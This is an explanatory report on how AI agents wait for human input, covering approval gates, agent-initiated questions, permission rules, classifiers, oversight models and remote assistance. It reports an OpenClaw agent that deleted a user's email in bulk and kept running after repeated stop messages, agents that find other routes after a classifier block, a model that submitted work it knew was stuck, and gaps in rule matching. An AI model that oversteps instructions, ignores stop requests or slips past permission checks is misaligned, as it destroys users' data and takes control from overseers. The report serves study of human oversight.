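# When an autonomous agent has to wait for a person: approval gates, agent-initiated calls, delay, control and failure

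## Agents, blocking calls and the person who is asked

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. Agents now write software, analyse data, draft documents and compare suppliers, and many run for minutes or hours with nobody watching. Sometimes an agent cannot continue without a person, because it lacks a fact that only the person has or needs permission for its next action. It then shows a question on the person's screen and stops work until they reply.

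Office software has long done something similar. An expense system, for example, holds a claim until a manager signs it, at a point the system's designer chose. An agent's model instead chooses its steps as it runs, so the pauses can come almost anywhere, and a person who runs several agents may find three of them stopped at once.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. To act, it needs ordinary software around it, usually called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The harness supplies the tools, assembles the text that the model reads, keeps the history, and holds the safety rules that determine which actions run at once, which require asking a person first, and which never run. The smallest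 system in the comparison is about 100 lines of code, a loop around a single tool that runs commands, and the largest run to a million lines.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, the agent that OpenAI sells for programming and other office work. It goes roughly like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt, which contains the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
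2. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model produces a response.
3. The response is either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, for example a price lookup with a part number and a quantity.
4. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle starts again.
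6. When the model produces a message in place of a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user. The message may report a finished job. It may also be a question.

A single pass from the user's request to the final message can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The model never acts directly on anything outside the conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes the division of labour this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." A proposed payment is only text until the harness acts on it, so the harness is a natural place to hold the payment back.

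The model also does no work between queries. Codex sends the conversation again with every query, and the server does not need to store the earlier ones. A "waiting" agent is therefore a stored conversation and a harness that has not yet sent the next query. Unless the prompt indicates the time, the model's input is the same whether a result took three seconds or three weeks to arrive.

An agent can call another agent. In Codex, according to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), the main agent starts a subagent by sending it a description of a job, and the subagent keeps its own conversation and reports back at the end. The agent that starts a subagent is its parent. According to Anthropic's manual page *Create custom subagents*, the coding agent Claude Code has a default limit of 20 subagents running at once in a session, and its subagents can start further subagents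 up to three layers down.

### Blocking and non-blocking calls

An agent that makes a blocking call does nothing more until the reply arrives, while one that makes a non-blocking call carries on with other work and handles the reply when it comes. Programmers also describe these calls as synchronous and asynchronous, respectively.

*AsyncTool* (2026), a test of how well models handle slow tools, gives the example of an agent with two unrelated tasks. One needs three tool calls in a fixed order and the other needs two. If each call takes ten seconds and the model's own time is negligible, an agent that blocks on each call needs fifty seconds to finish both tasks. An agent that starts the second task while the first call is still running needs about thirty. Gim and colleagues had already proposed asynchronous function calling for language models in 2024, according to the survey of earlier work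 in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026).

Blocking survived for a while because it is easier to build. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that sent several subagents to search the web and then waited for all of them to finish. One slow subagent could hold up everything, and the lead agent could not redirect the others in the meantime. The engineers accepted this because not waiting created other problems, such as combining results that arrive at different times, keeping shared information consistent and stopping errors from spreading. By late 2026, Claude Code's default was not to wait. A subagent started by the main conversation now runs in the background, and its result arrives later as a notification. If it needs permission, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name on it, and the user can deny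 that one action without stopping the subagent.

A non-blocking call helps only while the agent has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this mathematically for agents that share one person. Each task includes some independent work, meaning steps that do not depend on the missing answer. For example, an agent handling a purchase can extract suppliers' prices and work out the full delivered cost while it waits to learn the longest acceptable delivery time. The task is complete only when the agent has both finished the independent work and received its answer. If it finishes that work first, it has to wait, even if its designers classified the call as non-blocking.

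### How a person differs from a tool

Programs often have to wait, and engineers have established ways of handling this. For instance, the tool that lets Codex run commands takes a time limit in milliseconds as an input. An agent can question a person through the same mechanism it uses to look up a price, but the two calls behave very differently.

The most obvious difference is response time, measured from the agent's request until it can use the answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on its servers, describes waits of minutes for a short form that a person fills in during a tool call, and allows for months or years when an approval holds up a whole task. To avoid keeping a program running that long, the platform saves the task's state, lets the agent shut down and resumes the task when the decision arrives. The guide's sample code for expense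 claims sends a reminder after 4 hours, passes the claim to a more senior manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after 7 days.

Long waits of this kind are common enough to distort statistics. When Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex agents work each day in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, they had to exclude every gap of more than 30 minutes, because gaps that long mostly meant the agent was waiting for its user.

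People also fail without reporting it. When a server error stops a background subagent in Claude Code, its parent receives a message that names the error and includes the subagent's last output. A person who doesn't answer may have gone home, may still be reading the contract, or may have decided against the request and assumed that ignoring it would settle the matter. The harness receives nothing in any of these cases, so someone has to decide in advance how long a silence must last before it counts as a failure, and what the system does then. In Cloudflare's sample code, for example, the approval step returns an empty result when the time runs out, and the developer has to write the code that handles it.

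Several agents may also have to share one person. If too many agents use one database, a company can add a second copy, but it cannot copy the one manager who knows what the factory needs. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point in a week. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of users each accumulate about 71 hours or more of agent work in a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. The median employee there was at 2.5 hours, so only a minority share their attention among agents this heavily, though that minority is growing. Wang and colleagues give a small example in which two Codex agents have stopped and both need the same person. One is building a daily sales report and has to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout and has to know whether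 a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are easy, but each agent has to wait while the person deals with the other.

Finally, a person can refuse. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data, allows requests to the user in the middle of a task, and Zhu and Cai note that the user can accept, reject or cancel them. The meaning of a refusal depends on the request. Their review lists requests for missing information, approval of irreversible actions, resolution of policy conflicts, passwords, physical work and someone to take responsibility for judgments that the system cannot make. A refusal to share a password leaves the agent without something it needs, but a refusal to approve an order is a valid answer. If a manager says no, the agent should not try again as software ordinarily would after a failed web request.

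A subagent can also decline a job, but its reply lacks the user's authority. Claude Code puts a header on every report that a subagent returns as its result, stating that any approval claimed in the report has no authority from the user. That authority is a large part of why people accept the wait for the user's own reply.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to an automated process. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give definitions that work for machines of any sort:

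- **Human in the loop:** the machine works for a time, then stops and waits for a person's input before it continues.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine runs on its own while a person watches and can step in.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine runs on its own and people cannot intervene.

"The loop" here means more than the agent loop described above. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a law review article that uses the phrase for any algorithmic decision-making process.

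The labels apply to individual tasks. Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task, and give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger still picks the destination. Similarly, one purchasing agent can have a person out of the loop when it searches catalogues, on the loop when it writes to suppliers and in the loop when it places an order.

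A label can also overstate how much supervision a system gets. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, counted some weapons with a human supervisor as effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision was so limited. A manager who glances once a day at a screen of finished purchases is on the loop in a similarly limited sense.

For a system that has to deal with absent people, the practical difference is that the action stops if a person in the loop doesn't respond, but goes ahead if a person on the loop doesn't.

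### The purchasing example

One example will serve throughout. It resembles the procurement case that Wang and colleagues use, with invented numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

A manager oversees several purchasing agents, each handling a different purchase. An agent works for 30 minutes, collecting quotes, checking specifications and comparing delivered costs. It then needs an answer from the manager, such as the longest delivery time the factory can accept. The manager takes 3 minutes to read the question and reply, and the agent begins another 30 minutes of work. One round takes 33 minutes if the manager is free when the question arrives. With several agents, the manager will not always be free, so some questions will wait in a queue.

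One of the agents has found a supplier with the right parts at a good price. The order comes to 40,000 dollars, the price expires at 17:00, and the agent needs only the manager's approval. A rule in the harness may hold back every order of that size, or the model may have requested approval without a rule requiring it. Either way, the conversation is in storage and the harness has not acted on the text of the order. The manager may be at a desk nearby, or in a meeting that runs past 17:00, in which case the approval could come after the price has expired.

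*Human Tool* (2026) proposes making the comparison with a tool literal by presenting people to the model as callable tools, each with a written profile of the person's capabilities, information and authority. The manager's profile might list the ability to judge whether a supplier is reliable, knowledge of what the factory can tolerate, and the authority to commit 40,000 dollars. A search engine's profile could also list capabilities and information, but tools do not normally have authority over the program that calls them. The manager set these agents to work, can shut them down and will have to account for the money. During the pause, however, the manager occupies the same place in the code as a price lookup, because the program has made a call and needs the result for its next step.

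## Approval gates and agent-initiated calls

The purchasing agent with the 40,000-dollar order may have stopped because of a rule in the harness or because the model chose to ask. The manager's screen looks much the same either way. The pause is an approval gate if it would have happened even if the model had judged it unnecessary. Otherwise, it is an agent-initiated call.

The test applies to the pause, not to the action. A gate on large orders does nothing until the model tries to place one, so the model's choices still affect how often the manager hears from it. Once the model tries, the gate pauses the order whatever risk the model estimates. A developer could run the test literally by swapping in a model that never asks anyone anything and counting any remaining pauses as gates.

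Claude Code has both arrangements, and they share most of the same mechanism. In a guide for developers who build the agent into their own programs, Anthropic describes a single function that runs whenever Claude needs a person to respond. Execution stops until the function returns, indefinitely if necessary. The function receives the name of a tool. If that tool runs commands or writes files, Claude has tried something that no rule has approved, and the person sees the command or the file. If the tool is AskUserQuestion, Claude has decided to ask the person one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers.

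At an approval gate, the manager can look at the order itself, with its part number, quantity and price, whereas in an agent-initiated call the manager reads the model's description of the problem, which may leave out an important detail.

A gate also works only if someone has written a rule. Claude Code has allow rules, which let an action run, ask rules, which make the harness prompt the user, and deny rules, which block the action. According to Anthropic's manual, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If one rule requires a prompt for every upload and a narrower one allows uploads to a test server, the harness still prompts the user before uploading to the test server.

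### Instructions, blocks and handoffs

The instruction "ask before deleting anything", typed into the prompt, produces only calls by the test, though the user probably thinks of it as a rule. The model reads it along with the rest of the conversation and pauses only if it applies the instruction when it is about to delete something. According to the manual, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt shape what Claude tries to do without changing what Claude Code allows. A user who wants a gate has to put an ask rule in the settings.

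In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews most risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also blocks actions that would break limits the user has stated in conversation. If the user has written "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks a deployment, even if the agent has concluded that the review is over. This gives the user's instruction some force outside the agent's own model, but it is still weaker than a rule, because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation at every check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes the instruction, the classifier no longer enforces it. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write an ask rule or a deny rule.

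When the classifier blocks an action, the user may not hear about it in time to answer. The agent receives a refusal and often finds another way to do the job. If it asks the user for approval instead, that question is an agent-initiated call, even though the block came from outside the model, because the model could have carried on without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Those prompts are gates because they appear whatever the model concludes.

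The coding tool Cursor has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption of the user. Because the first percentage is of actions and the second is of chats, we can't use them to calculate the share of blocks that reach a person. Gomes and McPeak also say that in most blocked cases the agent can continue in a safer or narrower way.

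A customer's demand for a human is a different case because it comes from outside both the model and the harness. In many systems, this demand doesn't force a pause. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, a guide for companies that put AI agents on their phone and text lines, makes the transfer a tool that the model can call, with a field for the reason. The prompt tells the model to hand over when the customer explicitly asks for a person, when two attempts have failed, when the conversation concerns a billing dispute or account security, or when the customer sounds frustrated. The transfer is therefore an agent-initiated call, and the customer stays with the AI agent if the model misses the request or tries once more.

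A company could instead write ordinary code that transfers anyone who presses zero. The transfer would then happen regardless of how the model interpreted the conversation, so it would count as a gate under the test, even though nobody approves anything. The agent in Twilio's arrangement also doesn't really wait. On a phone call, it gives a last response, and then the system routes the caller to a person, who takes over the conversation. The customer waits for that person, but the agent's part has ended, so there is no question of how long it should wait for an answer.

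### What the agent needs from the person

The test shows who causes a pause. It leaves open what the person has to provide, and that determines who can answer at all.

| What the agent needs | Purchasing example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approval to place the 40,000-dollar order | Someone with authority over the money |
| Information | The longest delivery time the factory can accept | Anyone who has the fact |
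| Judgement | A choice between two suppliers that look equally good on paper | Someone whose experience or preference ought to decide |
| Credentials | The password for a supplier's ordering site | The account holder |
| Physical work | Measuring a part from a sample box | Anyone on the spot with the right instrument |

Many messages don't make clear whether a person is giving information or permission. If the agent asks whether three weeks is an acceptable delivery time and the manager writes "yes, fine", the manager has only supplied information, but the agent could easily take it as permission to order. A colleague in the factory might know the delivery limit better than the manager and still have no right to approve the purchase.

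Gates are mostly used to get permission, because the harness already has a proposed action and a person must decide whether it runs. The person can give more than a yes or no. In Claude Code, the developer's function can return an approval with changed inputs, so the manager could cut the quantity from 500 to 300 and approve that. Claude Code also has a planning mode that normally blocks all edits to the user's files until the user accepts a written plan. This pause does not depend on the model, but the person has to judge a whole approach rather than a single action.

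An agent can use a call to request anything in the table, including permission. It may ask "Shall I place the order?" even when no rule requires it to. The question looks exactly like an approval gate, so a manager who answers "no" may believe that the harness is blocking the order when only the model's compliance prevents it.

### How often agents stop themselves

The best public evidence on how the two arrangements combine in practice comes from one company's products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. The researchers could follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they could see the API calls only individually, each with its context, and could not link them into whole sessions.

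To learn why work stops, the researchers drew 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Claude itself then read the material and grouped the reasons. These were the five most common reasons for Claude to stop itself:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
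- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%)

Requests for judgement are the largest of the five groups, the next two are mostly requests for information, and requests for permission are the smallest. A company that planned only for approvals would be prepared for about a ninth of what Claude stopped for. It would need someone to choose between two designs, or to run a test and report the result, far more often than it would need someone to give approval.

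People interrupted Claude for other reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). When people supplied context or corrections, they had information that the agent needed but had not stopped to ask for.

The researchers also compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it, across about 500,000 sessions grouped by task complexity. Claude asked more often than people interrupted. Both rates rose with complexity, but Claude's rose faster, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can to some extent recognize its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The rates can't settle either question, because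 an agent that asked at random, but more often in longer jobs, would also show a rising rate.

Users, meanwhile, were removing gates. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

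That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic points out that the default settings push every newcomer towards approvals, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The experienced users were also unusually active, and their habits may never have resembled those of the typical newcomer. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

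In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The researchers describe these shares as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. The shares also don't distinguish approval gates from agent-initiated calls.

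These findings rely on Claude's own classifications. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking these against the raw conversations, though they validated against internal data where they could. The data covers one provider, and the Claude Code half is overwhelmingly about software. The product has also changed since then. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode removes most routine approval prompts and nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Both gates and calls are probably rarer on those plans now than in February, because of this product decision rather than users becoming more experienced.

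In a stricter mode, which Anthropic intends for automated test systems and scripts, the harness denies anything that would need a prompt. It also denies AskUserQuestion, so an agent cannot use that tool to ask the user anything, however uncertain it is. In the mode that skips permission checks, the model's questions still reach the user, and explicit ask rules still trigger prompts.

### Hiring a stranger

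RentAHuman is a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Its main attraction is physical work, which is not among Claude's five reasons. Software can search the site for workers by skill, location and price, post a paid task (a "bounty"), and release the payment afterwards. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary, lists some of the early jobs: checking that a shop's address exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph, and finding and watering a tree that looks dry. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by the summer.

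Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. Each poster's identifier on the site shows how the bounty arrived. People or programs posted 204 through the ordinary web page, 52 came through API keys, which are passwords for programs, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore attribute the last two groups, 99 bounties or 32.7%, to channels built for software.

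These 99 may include decisions by people as well as AI agents, because a person can run a script with an API key, or use a program that connects through the Model Context Protocol and approve every step. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser would count as a web user. The busiest account on the protocol posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. One account on that channel wanted somebody to bring a cold soft drink to a named place in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another, with the display name "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar think a coding assistant could hand out such work without its developer noticing, but they could not rule out a human operator behind these accounts.

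*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found a smaller share in a later count of 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those came from 20 display names. The labels come from users or the platform, so they are no stronger evidence than the channels, and the two counts measure different things. Physical action featured in 48.5% of all listings. Zhu and Cai caution that researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising. That would be difficult for now, because YeckehZaare found the two rival markets nearly empty.

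If a model decides to post a bounty, that is clearly a call under the gate/call test. It is an extreme case because the hired worker has no authority over the agent. The manager in the purchasing example answers the agent's questions and can also shut it down. The worker can turn the job down, do it badly or never reply, but has no power to stop the agent, change its goal or approve its next step. If the worker photographs a warehouse and adds "looks fine, go ahead and order", the photograph is useful, but the comment doesn't authorize the order.

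Workers may not know whether a person or an agent has hired them. The site's poster-type field was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 from the software channels. JURIST's commentator points out that an agent is not a legal person, so an unpaid worker has to work out whether to pursue the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform.

The marketplace was also a slow or unreliable way to get an answer in its first weeks. Of the 303 bounties, 168 were still open when Mehta and Deshkumar looked, and the posters had cancelled 50. Only 37 had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker filling the job. An agent that posted a bounty and paused until somebody did the work would, in most cases, still have been waiting. When work does get done, whoever posted the job may have no direct way to check it. YeckehZaare found that 37.1% of listings required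 a photograph as proof.

A company can combine the two arrangements. Posting a bounty spends money, so the harness can hold the bounty until the manager approves it. The agent would then have to pass one person's approval gate before it could make a call to another person. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend something like this for bounties above a set level of risk.

### What each arrangement misses

A gate works only if the action matches a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Programmers use the command "git push" to upload code to a shared store, and a Claude Code user can add an ask rule for commands that begin with those words. Anthropic states that the rule does not match a push with an option between "git" and "push", so the rule does not prompt the user. A small program that inspects the full text of each command can close this gap. The general problem remains because the rule checks a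 command's wording, while the user cares about its effect.

If the harness holds every purchase order above 10,000 dollars, two orders of 6,000 dollars to the same supplier go through without approval, whether the agent split them for a good reason or by accident. Some mistakes involve no action that a rule could catch, such as when an agent misreads a specification and drops the cheapest supplier from its list. The order that later reaches the manager will look reasonable because the missing supplier isn't on the screen.

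Calls can cover such cases because the model can stop at any point to ask about anything, but it has to detect the problem first. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do so. They took 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries and planted 1,131 gaps in them, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two contradictory requirements. One query had to count "quick" pit stops in motor racing without any definition of quick. The agent could put questions to a person simulated by another language model. That model gave the missing detail if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

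When given all the details at the start, the four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. OpenAI's GPT models rarely asked and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This happened in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, so detecting a gap and asking about it are evidently separate skills.

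The test is harsher than ordinary work because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that were almost impossible to solve by guessing, whereas in daily use a sensible guess is often right. Newer models have also replaced all four that they tested. They found that a smaller model asked better questions after training that rewarded relevant ones, so the weakness can be reduced. But calls fail because a model that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, and that problem would remain even if models improved a good deal.

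Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent could ask all its questions before starting work. On the database tasks, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description and access to the simulated person but not to the database. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps only became visible during the work, for example when the agent opened a table and found seven columns that could all be the "overall" rating.

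Using approval gates and agent-initiated calls together misses fewer mistakes than using either alone, but some still get through. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a measurement in inches as millimetres and orders $8,000 worth of bolts. The order is below the $10,000 limit, so the harness lets it through. The model has found a part number that matches its reading of the specification, so it doesn't send the manager a question. The manager first learns of the mistake when the bolts arrive.

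## Who holds control when the agent asks

When an agent pauses for approval through an agent-initiated call, it decides when to ask, writes the question, and decides what to do about the answer. The agent still looks obedient, and the manager appears to be in charge, because the manager can answer "no" to the question about the 40,000-dollar order.

Control over an agent consists of several powers that different parties can hold. The table compares approval gates and agent-initiated calls with continuous monitoring, in which a person watches the agent as it works.

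| Power | Approval gate | Agent-initiated call | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the exchange | Whoever wrote the rule | The agent | The person |
| Frame the question and the options | The harness, which displays the proposed action | The agent | The person, using whatever the screen displays |
| Refuse | The person | The person | The person |
| Enforce the refusal | The harness | The agent's own model | The harness, through a stop control |
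| Stop the agent unasked | The person, if someone has built a stop control | The person, if someone has built a stop control | The person |

The person can refuse in every column, so the ability to refuse is weak evidence of who is in control. Monitoring gives the person the most power in principle, but they can use it only while they watch closely enough to notice a problem.

Some designs put another party between the agent and the person. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent that needs human input sends its request to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, and the orchestrator decides whether a person sees it. The orchestrator can also start a review itself, for example when costs mount. Under this design, a manager who hears nothing can't tell whether the agents asked nothing or the orchestrator withheld their requests.

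### "The person can say no"

A company that runs agents might argue that the person can say no, so the person is in control. The conclusion follows only if four other things are true:

1. The person gets a question whenever it matters.
2. The person sees what matters.
3. The person has time to judge.
4. The agent obeys the answer.

An agent that doesn't notice a problem doesn't ask about it, as Trinh and colleagues found with their planted gaps. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which, at every step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person's choice has an effect only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded any other override, to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and they accept that safety then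 depends on the agent's willingness to submit to oversight. A manager who chose to check every order would still see none of the orders that the agent decided not to raise.

The best reply is that an agent can learn when to ask, as Overman and Bayati's experiments also show. In one, an agent had to cross a grid, and its original route ran through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. After both had learned by trial and error, the agent asked when it came near the lava, the simulated human took over there, and the agent reached its goal without touching any. The researchers then trained two language models, one playing the human, on simulated office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to oversee at the risky points, and safety violations fell.

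They also prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' payoffs, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the person worse off. The designer has to set the rewards to meet those conditions. Neither experiment included a real person with other work to do.

An agent can also ask too late, after it has done something irreversible. Zhu and Cai call such an exchange "notification rather than control". For example, the purchasing agent might email the supplier to accept the price and only then ask the manager whether it is acceptable.

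*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) objects that agents present their work to people "on their own terms". The full record of a run includes the model's reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other programs, and it grows faster than anyone can read. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. If an agent wrongly drops the cheapest supplier from a list it gives a manager, the manager can reject the suppliers on the list but can't choose the missing one.

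Managers have always decided from summaries that other people wrote. They keep control by opening the original documents from time to time and by replacing employees whose summaries mislead them. A manager who opens some of the quotes can reasonably claim to control an agent in the same way. The claim is much weaker for a manager who reads only the agent's question, because the mistakes that matter most would be missing from that question.

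*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. A blocking call, in which the agent waits for an answer, partly solves this problem because the manager can take as long as the task allows. The manager may still be under pressure from a deadline, such as a price that expires at 17:00, or from three other agents with questions of their own.

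*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. This gives the person more time for each question, but somebody has to choose the points beforehand, and if they choose poorly, some questions will again never reach the person.

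### Waymo's cars ask for advice

Whether an agent must obey the person it asks depends partly on its design. Waymo's driverless taxis are a large-scale example of a system that doesn't have to. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the car's software needs information, it sends a request to the company's remote assistance staff. A staff member replies with advice, which the software can use or reject.

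The staff don't monitor any car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That is enough only when few cars send requests at once, and many did during a power cut in San Francisco.

The software therefore starts the exchange and decides whether the answer counts. Staff can object to a manoeuvre only if the software asks them.

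Letting the software reject advice makes sense because the car's sensors are at the scene, while the staff member sees it from a distance and slightly late. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, collects answers from seven driverless-vehicle companies and quotes a similar argument from Zoox. Zoox says that if a remote worker's picture is out of date, its robotaxi won't act on guidance that conflicts with reality. A car that followed every instruction would repeat its advisers' mistakes. Software that can reject advice may still follow bad advice, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after acting on wrong information from a staff member.

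None of the seven companies told the senator how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on human help. The companies also give their staff different powers. Unlike Waymo's advisers, Tesla's staff can take over a car remotely and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo denies in the title of its post that its advisers control the cars. They mostly supply information, and the software isn't overriding an instruction when it ignores information. The same design would mislead the manager in the purchasing example, who believes that answering "no" will stop the order.

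### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took her messages by phone. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so, but it went ahead without her approval.

This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the inbox's size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the stored conversation to make room, and that this removed her instruction. The agent then began deleting her email in bulk.

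According to the screenshot she posted, Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the processes there.

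Yue had typed her instruction into the conversation, which did not create an approval gate. Once compaction removed the instruction, the model no longer had an instruction to ask for her approval. A rule in the harness that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have survived compaction.

In her later messages, Yue tried to stop the agent without being asked, and these failed for a different reason. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, the plain word "stop". If they were right, a message containing only that word would have made the harness stop the agent, while her longer messages went to the model as ordinary text. She had the power to stop the agent, but under pressure she could do so only by getting to the machine.

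A stop control would also have come too late for the emails already gone, unless she could recover them. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that emergency switches and rollbacks (tools that return a system to an earlier state) may do little good once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions.

### The off-switch game

Yue's agent waited only as long as it had an instruction to wait. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether an agent could have a reason of its own to let a person decide. In their model, an agent has an action in mind, and the action has some value to the person, which we can call U. The agent wants to maximise that value but doesn't know what it is. The person does know. The agent has three choices:

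- **Act** without consulting the person, which yields U.
- **Stop**, which yields 0.
- **Ask**, which means proposing the action and waiting. If the person allows it, the result is U. If the person switches the agent off, the result is 0.

Suppose the parts have a 60% chance of fitting. If they fit, the purchase gains the company $10,000, and if they don't, it loses $20,000. The manager can tell whether they will fit, but the agent can't.

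- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Asking a manager who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfect judge is never worse than the other two choices. Its advantage over the better of them is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (6 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (8 here). Neither amount can be negative. If the agent thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, asking is strictly better, even if the agent is 99% sure the action is good.

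Managers make mistakes. If the manager approves all of the good orders and a share m of the bad ones, asking is worth 6 − 8m. This is 2 at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 0.75, above which the agent would do better to stop without asking. If the manager also rejects a share r of the good orders, asking is worth 6(1 − r) − 8m. When the manager rejects a fifth of the good orders, asking is worse than stopping if the manager approves more than 60% of the bad ones.

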